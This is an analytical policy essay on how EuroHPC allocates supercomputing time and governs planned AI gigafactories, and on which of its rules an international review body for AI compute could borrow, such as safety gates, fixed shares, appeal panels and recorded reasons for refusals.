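The best-documented strategic user is Destination Earth, an EU programme to build a detailed digital replica of the planet for studying climate change and extreme weather. Its first phase, which ran from December 2021 to June 2024, had €150 million in funding, according to HPCwire's *Destination Earth Takes Form as EuroHPC's Flagship Workload* (2023). The preamble of the 2021 regulation recognises the programme as strategic.

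EuroHPC JU's *Decision of the Governing Board of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking No 65/2024* (2024) describes how Destination Earth renewed its access for 2025 and 2026. On 1 October 2024, the programme asked for time on five machines: LUMI, Leonardo, MareNostrum 5, MeluXina and, once it opened to users, JUPITER. The executive director assessed whether the request was relevant and sent the conclusions to the Commission, which agreed that the project was strategic. The director assessed the technical criteria only after the Commission had agreed. The board endorsed the assessment on 27 November.

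The whole process took eight weeks. The decision mentions no outside reviewers and no comparison with other projects that could have used the same computing time. *Harnessing EuroHPC to build digital twins of the Earth*, by ECMWF, the European weather forecasting centre that works on the programme, states that the Commission granted the access through EuroHPC. The Commission's opinion does seem to have mattered most.

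EuroHPC limits how much computing time other users lose to strategic projects. It reserves 10 percent of its time for strategic EU initiatives, its executive director, Anders Jensen, said in a talk reported by HPCwire. Destination Earth is guaranteed half of that reserve, or 5 percent of EuroHPC's time on each machine. It may also use the other half until EuroHPC admits another strategic project, and it can lose time it doesn't use. On a machine with 100 million node hours a year, of which the Union has half, the reserve would be 5 million node hours, with 2.5 million guaranteed to Destination Earth.

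This is still a lot of computing for one programme. Destination Earth used about 6.5 million node hours on ordinary processors and 4.2 million on GPUs between 2023 and 2025, according to slides by Wood. In another set of slides, from autumn 2025, Wood counts 145 million node hours awarded to 2,334 projects since 2021, so Destination Earth used about as much as 170 average projects. The comparison is rough because a GPU node hour is worth more than an ordinary one and the two sets of figures cover different periods.

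In October 2026, EuroHPC JU published a decision extending the access to 2027 and 2028. The board first selected the programme in November 2022, so by the end of 2028 the programme will have had six years of access without competing for it. This has a practical justification, since a programme with permanent staff and specialised software can't easily stop for six months because it narrowly lost a competition. But the board would also find it hard to refuse a programme that the law names as strategic and that the EU has paid for.

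EuroHPC has used the strategic route for AI training too. OpenEuroLLM, a project to build open-source language models for all the EU's official languages, has strategic access to several machines, including LUMI, Leonardo, JUPITER and MareNostrum 5. *OpenEuroLLM secures strategic access to multiple supercomputers*, the project's announcement, calls it the first AI project with such access to several machines at once. The steps in the 2024 decision on Destination Earth do not include a check on whether a project could be dangerous. If EuroHPC followed the same steps for OpenEuroLLM, it decided that the models were important to Europe and could run well on the machines, but did no safety check.

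Destination Earth's awards appear in published board decisions, but a defence request under Article 17(9) needs no board decision and might leave no similar record. The public therefore can't easily tell whether, or how often, the Union has used this power.

### The missing words about civilian use

Article 16(1) of the 2021 text says that the use of EuroHPC supercomputers "shall focus on civilian applications". This was always weaker than CERN's ban on military work, because a focus allows other uses and the same sentence preserves the Union's right to defence access. The Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) replaced the paragraph with one that omits the words about civilian applications but keeps the exception for defence. The new paragraph still reserves the machines primarily for publicly funded research, public sector applications and innovation by smaller firms.

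The change makes little difference to the Union, which could already get defence time by asking for it, but it may matter more to host countries. The civilian focus applied to the whole machine, including the host's share, while Article 17(9) covers only requests from the Union. Under the new text, a host that wanted its defence ministry to use some of that share could argue that this is a public sector application.

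The change may also matter in the ordinary competitions, where a team with a defence-related project now faces one fewer objection to its eligibility. If such teams apply, the change will extend peer review to some military research that panels would not have seen before.

Neither the preamble of the 2026 regulation nor the announcement by EuroHPC JU (2026) gives a reason for omitting the civilian wording. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Regulation on amending Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2025) justifies the amendment in general terms, citing the need for a legal basis for gigafactories and the opportunity to add quantum technologies. The Council had also amended the regulation in 2024 to help AI start-ups. If the civilian wording was already gone by then, there would have been no omission to explain in the later documents.

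Governments do not seem to have disputed the wording on civilian use. The Council of the EU's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173 as regards EuroHPC* (2025), a note written before ministers met that December, lists the main changes governments had made to the Commission's proposal. None of those listed concerns civilian use, and the note records that no delegation objected to the final compromise. This is weak evidence of agreement on the point, because delegations may not have discussed it.

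The civilian focus may have been left out because governments wanted more room for security work. The 2026 regulation lists "security-use needs" among those that European computing technology should serve. The omission could also have been meant to tidy the text, since a civilian focus was hard to reconcile with a right to defence access.

### What public money buys in a gigafactory

The 2026 regulation's new Article 12b covers AI gigafactories, which must be able to handle very large AI models from development to large-scale use. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) sets the minimum size at the equivalent of 75,000 Nvidia H100 chips for a moderate site and 100,000 for a larger one. JUPITER, EuroHPC's most powerful existing machine for AI, has the equivalent of about 24,000. At half their top speed, 75,000 H100s would reach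 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about four hours. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban most training runs above that size.

A private consortium builds and runs each gigafactory. The Union pays up to 17 percent of the capital cost of the computing equipment, or promises to buy access time of equal value. One or more participating states must at least match this. EuroHPC JU also capped the national contribution at 17 percent in guidance written before the call. The consortium pays for the rest of the equipment, the running costs and the data centre building, which the public contribution does not cover.

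Each side gets access time in proportion to its contribution to the equipment. If the Union and the states both pay the maximum, the consortium keeps 100 − 17 − 17 = 66 percent of the access time. The table applies this to a site with the equivalent of 100,000 H100s.

| Who pays | Share of time | Equivalent in H100s | Who chooses the users |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 17% | 17,000 | EuroHPC, under the board's rules |
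| Participating states | 17% | 17,000 | Each state for its own part |
| Private consortium | 66% | 66,000 | The consortium, with limits on foreign customers |

Public bodies control all the computing time on EuroHPC's large supercomputers, but the private share of a gigafactory alone would be nearly three times the size of JUPITER.

The private share could also be higher than 66 percent, because the call caps EU funding at fixed amounts in euros. According to Quartz (2026), a moderate site can receive up to €100 million from the EU in a first phase and €400 million in a second, and a larger site up to twice as much. If the equipment for a moderate site cost €4 billion, the maximum of €500 million would buy the Union 12.5 percent of the time. If the states contributed the same amount, the consortium would keep 75 percent.

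The Governing Board decides how to use the Union's part. It must make time free for public bodies and for smaller firms' own innovation, and reserve capacity for EU-funded research. The Union may also give free time to projects that develop open frontier AI models. EuroHPC would choose these projects through an EU-wide competition, which is the closest Article 12b comes to requiring merit review.

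The board must also write separate rules for strategic projects and for projects "related to security". Article 12b does not repeat the duty to grant defence access whenever the Union asks, and its paragraph on security access does not mention defence. The board could therefore make access for security projects harder to obtain than under Article 17(9), for instance by requiring a vote on each one, or it could copy the existing procedure.

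Oversight of what users do is also uneven. Each gigafactory must send the board an annual audit report and data on how users spent the Union's time. Article 12b does not require the same report for the private consortium's time. However, each site's hosting agreement must give the Union "effective and proportionate" scrutiny, and it could require such a report.

### Prior approval for foreign customers

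Each gigafactory will have a public governance body made up of the Commission and the states that help fund the site. The consortium manages the site but needs the body's explicit approval for certain decisions, including major changes of ownership, moving critical assets out of the EU and significant changes to the gigafactory's purpose. The consortium also needs approval for any access agreement with a non-EU entity that might raise concerns about the EU's strategic interests, autonomy or security.

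Suppose a company from outside the EU wants to rent the equivalent of 20,000 H100s for six months from the private part of a gigafactory. If the deal might raise a security concern, the consortium can't sign it until the public body agrees, even if the chips would otherwise sit idle. This power is more like a safety gate than anything at the telescopes or CERN. Governments can block the use of computing they did not pay for, and they don't have to show that another customer deserves the time more.

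However, the body will approve customers, and Article 12b doesn't require it to look at their workloads. An EU company could train a dangerous model on the same chips without triggering the rule. The article also leaves open who decides whether a deal "might raise concerns". If the consortium decides, it will have a commercial reason to conclude that a deal doesn't. The hosting agreement could prevent this by requiring the consortium to report every foreign contract above a certain size.

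The company or public body that leads a gigafactory consortium must be based in the EU and controlled by EU owners. According to the tender specifications, a gigafactory must also keep operational data, including telemetry (automatic records of how the machines run), inside the EU and out of reach of ineligible foreign entities. This is meant to persuade European companies and governments to bring their most sensitive work. The same rule could make it difficult to admit American or Chinese inspectors under an international agreement, since they would want to see telemetry.

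The regulation also sets voting rules for the Governing Board's decisions about these public bodies. For each gigafactory, states vote in proportion to the money they have committed to it. A decision needs at least 75 percent of all votes, including those of absent members, so staying away has the same effect as voting no.

The Union has half the votes on other gigafactory matters. If it has half here too, the states divide the other half. Suppose Spain provides 70 percent of the national money for a site and Portugal 30 percent. Spain has 35 percent of the votes and Portugal 15 percent. The Union and Spain together have 85 percent, enough to pass a decision. The Union and Portugal have 65 percent, and Spain and Portugal have 50 percent, neither of which is enough. The Union and Spain can therefore each block a decision, but Portugal can't. At a site with a single funding state, the Union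 and that state must agree on everything.

The hosting agreement will set the public body's working arrangements, and the regulation does not specify whether the body must use the same voting weights to approve a foreign customer. If the body does use them, refusing a customer will be much easier than accepting one, because a deal will need 75 percent of the vote to go ahead. That might suit a body concerned with safety, but it would also let a large funder cite strategic interests to turn away a foreign competitor of its own companies.

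### Where the gigafactory call stands

EuroHPC opened the AI gigafactory call on 30 July 2026, for up to four moderate sites and three larger ones. It had hoped to open the call in February, but did not announce until June that its board had adopted a model agreement for jointly buying computing time. Eighteen EU countries, including France, Germany, Italy, Poland and Spain, had signed the agreement when the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform published *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November*.

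The November deadline has since moved. Bids for the larger sites were due on 3 December 2026. In early November, EuroHPC JU extended the deadline for the moderate sites to 4 February 2027, to give governments time to finish their budgets and commit the money. The first winners are therefore unlikely to be chosen before 2027. The Commission wants the gigafactories operating by mid-2028, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train next-generation AI technologies* (2026).

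The Commission puts the total investment at €30 billion, but only about €1 billion of EU money is firm, as Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) points out. This matches the first-phase maximum for all seven sites. The second phase could add €4 billion, depending on the EU's next long-term budget. Until governments agree on that budget, the EU can't be sure it will have enough money to claim its full 17 percent.

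Independent experts and a financial institution evaluate the bids, and the Governing Board selects the sites with their support. EuroHPC told governments in its guidance that they would have no part in evaluating or selecting bids, which is hard to reconcile with their seats on the board. The criteria are also partly political, because the experts must score each bid's contribution to Europe's strategic autonomy and technological sovereignty.

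### Do the exceptions protect peer review or empty it?

EuroHPC's exceptions arguably protect its review panels. If Destination Earth had to compete, the Commission would badly want it to win, and reviewers might feel pressure to grade it generously. With a separate reserve, the Commission gets its computing and the panels can rank everyone else on merit. The size of the reserve is known in advance: 10 percent of the Union's time, which is no more than a twentieth of a large machine's time.

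One can also argue that the exceptions leave peer review to decide only on projects whose rejection would matter little to governments. Even an independent panel has no influence over the most important requests if it never sees them. Scientists might accept this arrangement because they keep most of the computing time, even though no expert could refuse the requests with the largest consequences for security.

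The evidence on strategic access to the existing supercomputers fits the first argument better. The reserve is capped, EuroHPC publishes the decisions, and there is no well-known case of the board changing a panel's list to help a favoured project. The arrangement would look worse if the board raised the cap each time a new programme became strategic. OpenEuroLLM's arrival makes this a real possibility, because training language models can use as much computing as anyone will provide.

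Defence access fits the second argument. Article 17(9) sets no maximum, and the director has no stated ground for refusing. The board's conditions may set a limit, but a government that considered a project essential to its defence would probably press to change it.

Even if EuroHPC awarded all of the Union's time on the gigafactories by open competition, reviewers would allocate at most 17 percent of each site's computing time. But if consortia build all seven at the minimum size and the Union pays its full share, that 17 percent will add up to the equivalent of about 102,000 H100s, more than four times the whole of JUPITER. Merit review could therefore govern much more AI computing than it does now.

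None of this shows that governments would accept a panel's refusal of a project they considered vital. A clear test would be a defence project that lost an ordinary competition and for which the Union then chose not to request direct access. No such case is well known, and the rules make one unlikely. As long as a government can get computing time by having its project declared strategic or essential to defence, it has little reason to dispute the reviewers' decisions.

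## What would carry over to a review body for AI compute

A review body for AI compute can learn more from existing facilities about ranking projects and dividing time than about refusing dangerous projects. Proposals for governing AI compute tend to cover only one of these tasks.

### Who would approve a workload

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has the most detailed safety gate. Before a training run that needs American and Chinese approval, a government would have to give the technical body all the training code and data and an estimate of the run's size. The inspectors would then check that the code used only techniques on an approved list. During training, the technical body could ask for copies of the unfinished model and order a pause if its abilities or behaviour looked worrying. The exceptions the body grants could cover medicine, safety testing and self-driving vehicles,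 but either the United States or China could veto them. The articles on training and chips do not rank projects or divide computing time among countries.

An older idea was to build the approval into the chips. Sastry and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, described chips that would start a large job only after several parties had signed it cryptographically, much like the locks on nuclear weapons that need more than one authorised person to open them. Regulators, independent auditors or an international body could hold the votes and vetoes. They called the method speculative and perhaps justified only in extreme cases. It would stop one developer from taking a huge risk alone, but it would also give every veto-holder great power over technical progress. They did not choose among the possible veto-holders, and they noted that nobody had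 found a widely accepted way to govern a CERN for AI.

CFG's two reports concern an institution that builds AI, so they deal more with choosing projects. *CERN for AI* (Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the institution's leaders divide computing among three to ten research programmes, and leaves the representation of governments to a second report. The second report proposes that each programme's director spend three months refining a plan with a panel of independent experts. The panel would make a recommendation, and the leaders would decide and then assign the programme to a higher or lower security tier.

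A board of member governments, with votes partly weighted by investment, would approve major increases in scale and the release of important models. CFG would keep governments out of everyday decisions because they might favour programmes that help their own industries. The chapters on governance, membership and funding set no national shares of computing time, so a country that paid a lot but won few programmes would have to complain through the board.

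Brundage wants decisions to need wider approval as the stakes rise, but he leaves open which decisions should need consensus and which only a majority. He worries that a member with a secret AI project could vote to slow the joint project while its own caught up. One of his remedies is to choose some decision-makers by lot. He also suggests that companies might share a site's power and security but keep separate chips, so they would not have to compete for time.

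Other plans rely more on general limits and inspections than on choosing between applicants. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2023) proposes that an international agency and its member countries agree on limits on computation, which the countries would then write into law. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a plan by Haydn Belfield that combines national rules, an agreement on secure chips and an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) also takes the IAEA as a model. Existing public computing pools leave allocation to officials. According to *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, administrators of the American pool, rather than its users, decide who is eligible and who gets time.

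### A year in a hypothetical pool

An invented example shows how the gate, the ranking and the shares would interact. Suppose three blocs of countries own 100,000 accelerators, or AI chips. If the chips run all year, they provide 876 million accelerator-hours. Bloc A pays 50 percent of the cost, B pays 30 percent and C pays 20 percent. The director keeps 5 percent of the time, or 43.8 million hours, which leaves 832.2 million for the blocs.

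A large project that uses 20,000 accelerators for 90 days takes 43.2 million accelerator-hours, about 4.9 percent of the pool's hours for the year. If the chips are H100s running at half their top speed, the project performs about 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, roughly 150 times the general limit in the draft treaty. The largest run that the treaty would normally allow needs only about 280,000 accelerator-hours, and the pool could do about 3,000 such runs a year. Under a cap that strict, little training would need rationing, and the ranking would mostly concern inference. The example therefore assumes a looser agreement, under which large runs are legal if they pass a safety gate.

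Suppose that teams propose 40 runs of this size.

| | Bloc A | Bloc B | Bloc C | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Million hours available | 416.1 | 249.7 | 166.4 | 832.2 |
| Runs proposed | 17 | 15 | 8 | 40 |
| Runs that pass the gate | 15 | 12 | 7 | 34 |
| Runs chosen on merit alone | 8 | 9 | 2 | 19 |
| Runs chosen within fixed shares | 9 | 5 | 3 | 17 |

The gate removes six proposals, however good their science. If merit alone decided among the rest, the best 19 would fit. With fixed shares, B loses four runs and A and C gain one each. The total falls to 17 because no bloc's share divides evenly into runs of this size. Together the blocs have 97.8 million hours left over, which they could use for smaller jobs or carry into the next year, much as ALMA evens out its regional shares over two years.

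Suppose every proposal from B fails the gate one year, A and C use B's hours in proportion to their own shares, and B's proposals pass again the following year. The table shows how many runs each bloc gets under three rules.

| Rule for B's unused time | This year (A, B, C) | Next year (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| It lapses | 13, 0, 5 | 9, 5, 3 |
| B saves it for later | 13, 0, 5 | 5, 11, 2 |
| A and C pay B for it | 13, 0, 5 | 9, 5, 3 |

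If the time lapses, B has paid 30 percent of the bills for nothing, while A and C get 18 runs instead of 12. A and C therefore gain from finding B's projects unsafe, and B will suspect them even if the gate was fair. The blocs could remove this incentive by leaving B's hours unused, but more than a quarter of the pool would then go unused.

Saving the time gives every bloc roughly what it paid for when averaged over two years. But A has to accept five runs in the second year instead of its usual nine, and may be unwilling if it is competing with B. B's claim also grows if B keeps failing. After three years without any time, B would be owed about 749 million hours, or 90 percent of what the blocs can use in a year. CFG puts the average life of AI chips at four years, so a long dispute could last longer than the chips.

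If A and C pay B for the extra time they use, they have less to gain from a refusal. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, B would receive about $500 million. B might still prefer a powerful model of its own. It could also spend the money on chips outside the pool and do the refused runs there, unless the agreement covered all large clusters.

The least bad arrangement is probably a mixture. B could first use its share for work that passes the gate, such as running existing models, and then lend the remaining hours to A and C for a fixed period. A and C would pay for any hours they had not returned by the end of that period.

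### Idle chips and models that can be copied

Unlike a telescope panel, a safety gate may have to refuse projects even when computing time is available. Leaving B's share of the hypothetical pool unused would waste about $1.4 million of computing a day at the assumed price, and the gate's staff would face pressure to approve something.

Reviewers who reject a project could often approve another use for the chips. Sastry and colleagues discuss a "compute reserve", in which governments buy most of the newest chips and control how quickly developers get them. The reserve could use the chips it held back for graphics or for less risky AI projects. This works only if inspectors can tell permitted work from forbidden work. Where they can't, the draft treaty requires the owner to switch the chips off. The EU's rules for gigafactories already let public bodies block certain foreign customers on security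 grounds, which shows that governments have some willingness to leave chips idle for security.

Training also leaves behind a model that its owner can copy and use on other machines. Equal shares of computing time may bring very unequal benefits, because one successful model could be worth more than all the others together. And if the review body approves a dangerous run by mistake, ending the developer's access to the pool will not remove the model.

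A second review, after training but before the model's release, would help because reviewers could test the model itself. Before training, they have to guess what it will be able to do, and Scher and colleagues limit computation partly because nobody can reliably predict this. After the second review, CFG suggests publishing the safer models, licensing riskier ones to approved companies, and keeping the most dangerous on the institution's own computers, where customers could use them without obtaining a copy.

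But a thief could bypass the second gate, and Sastry and colleagues say that securely transferring a model to other countries is extremely challenging. Someone with a copy can also change the model through further training, and the draft treaty would not require approval for small changes of this kind.

### Hidden purposes, rival reviewers and secrets

Astronomers have little reason to lie about what they want to observe, and the telescope's records show where it pointed. An AI developer, by contrast, could describe a model meant for attacking computer networks as a tool for defending them. Inspectors can check part of what a developer declares. The draft treaty lets the technical body rerun a declared workload to see whether it gives the same result. *The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes that inspectors look more closely when a pattern of chip use does not match what the operator declared.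 CERN's scrutiny group similarly compares the experiments' figures with the grid's own records.

Such checks can show that a developer ran the declared code, but not what the developer will do with the model. The same training may teach a model both to repair software flaws and to exploit them. Allocation depends on knowing in advance which users and projects will do harm, which is why Sastry and colleagues call it a blunt tool. A review body would do better to judge what anyone could do with the model than to rely on the applicant's stated purpose. Applicants would then gain less by lying, though the body would also refuse some honest projects.

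Few people are qualified to make these judgements, and most of them work for companies that would apply for approval. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps only hundreds are critical to the most advanced models. ALMA can let rivals review one another because each reviewer sees only a small share of the proposals. But in the hypothetical pool, 34 proposals compete for 17 runs, so a reviewer who marked down a rival could expect to improve their own chances significantly.

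A rival's hostility could be useful at the gate, because a competitor understands the technology and has a strong incentive to find dangers that the applicant missed. Brundage proposes that companies test one another's models for flaws. A review body could similarly take evidence from rivals and leave the decision to its own staff. Juijn and colleagues allow an average of €500,000 a year for each employee of their institution. At that rate, 100 reviewers would cost €50 million a year, only about 3 percent of what a year of the hypothetical pool's time would be worth.

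Even well-paid reviewers will make mistakes, and two panels of astronomers often choose different winners from the same proposals. The draft treaty reduces the risk of missing a dangerous run by letting either inspector refuse. Suppose each inspector misses one dangerous run in five and wrongly refuses one safe run in ten. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss only one dangerous run in 25, but together they will refuse 19 percent of the safe ones. That may be acceptable if one dangerous model could do irreversible harm. However, the calculation assumes honest mistakes, and these inspectors would work for rival governments.

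Secrecy makes the review harder still. ALMA can publish the abstracts of its high-priority projects, but leading AI companies often conceal even how much computing they used. The draft treaty offers some protection, since the technical body's staff would see training data under supervision and inspectors could not take away data or storage devices. But another article requires the technical body to pass everything it learns, unfiltered, to the American and Chinese governments. A Chinese company's training code could therefore reach US intelligence agencies, and an American company's could reach Chinese ones. The approved list of techniques would limit the damage somewhat, because developers limited to known methods would have fewer secrets to lose.

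Sastry and colleagues suggest that cryptography might eventually let a developer prove a fact about a training run without revealing anything else about it. Until such methods work, governments will probably want to keep foreign inspectors away from their most sensitive computers. The draft treaty lets the technical body give inspectors less physical access to sensitive sites and rely more on automatic monitoring. Military data centres could then get the least direct inspection, even though they are among the sites a rival would most want inspected.

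### The cost of delay and the lack of alternatives

A six-month wait rarely spoils an astronomy proposal. In AI, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen about threefold a year, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. At that rate, a competitor who started six months later could match the delayed project with about 40 percent less computing. Delay would matter less under an agreement that delayed everyone equally, and the draft treaty also restricts the research behind these gains.

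Full-time reviewers could work faster than visiting scientists who meet twice a year. The draft treaty already requires a government accused of a violation to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. But the article on training sets no deadline for the inspectors, so one of them could block a run by never answering. If an inspector missed a deadline, the case could go to a more senior official, who would have to decide, because treating silence as approval would be unsafe.

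A refused astronomer can often apply to another facility. A review body for AI compute works only if a refused developer can't go elsewhere, so a mistaken refusal may end the project, and the case for an appeal is stronger than in astronomy. The draft treaty lets inspectors ask for changes instead of refusing outright, which would save some projects. However, its formal dispute process covers only disputes between governments, which go to a council that at first consists of the United States and China and needs consensus to act. If a Chinese inspector blocked an American company's run, China could probably block a ruling against the inspector.

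One solution would be an appeal panel that could order a new review by different inspectors but could not approve the run. This would give developers some protection against careless or biased refusals without creating an easier route to approval. It would also add to the delay, and a government determined to stop a run could tell its second inspector to refuse as well.

### Four rules worth borrowing

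A review body should check projects for safety before a panel ranks them, as E-RIHS does with its technical check. If the ranking came first, the staff checking safety would know which refusals would cause the most trouble. The Webb telescope's staff save effort by checking only the winning proposals, but a compute pool with 40 very large runs to consider each year has few enough to check them all. The safety check would be less reliable than the technical one, because laboratory staff can usually establish whether an instrument will work, while AI inspectors would have to rely on indirect signs of danger, such as the amount of computation and the training techniques, and a dangerous model could pass on both.

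Members should also be able to see how much time each has used, as they can at ALMA and the ESRF. An AI body could add how many of each bloc's proposals were refused at the gate, which would make one-sided refusals hard to hide. But every rival would know from an entry of 43.2 million hours that someone had just trained a large model. The body could publish yearly totals and show the details only to the members' inspectors, though the totals would still reveal a good deal about a bloc with very few projects.

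A cap on the director's reserve limits favouritism at a telescope, where 5 percent of the time covers many small requests. In the hypothetical pool, 5 percent is just enough for one large training run, so a director could spend the whole reserve on a single government's project. The pool would need a second limit on the size of any one award, and the safety gate would have to apply to the reserve too. But a real emergency, such as an attack that used AI, might need more computing than the second limit allowed. The draft treaty has the opposite problem, because its article on training doesn't cap how many exceptions the technical body may grant or how much computing they may use.

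Finally, officials should record their reasons whenever they make an exception or refuse a run. EuroHPC publishes its decisions on strategic access, although it might not do so for defence projects. The draft treaty would require a country that attacked a data centre to stop a forbidden project to publish its purpose and the conditions under which it would end the attack, but an inspector who refused a training run would not have to give any reason. Some reasons would have to stay among the members, because a full explanation might reveal a dangerous technique or an intelligence source. To prevent officials from writing "national security" on every refusal, the rules could require each refusal to name the test that the project failed, in enough detail for another inspector to repeat it.
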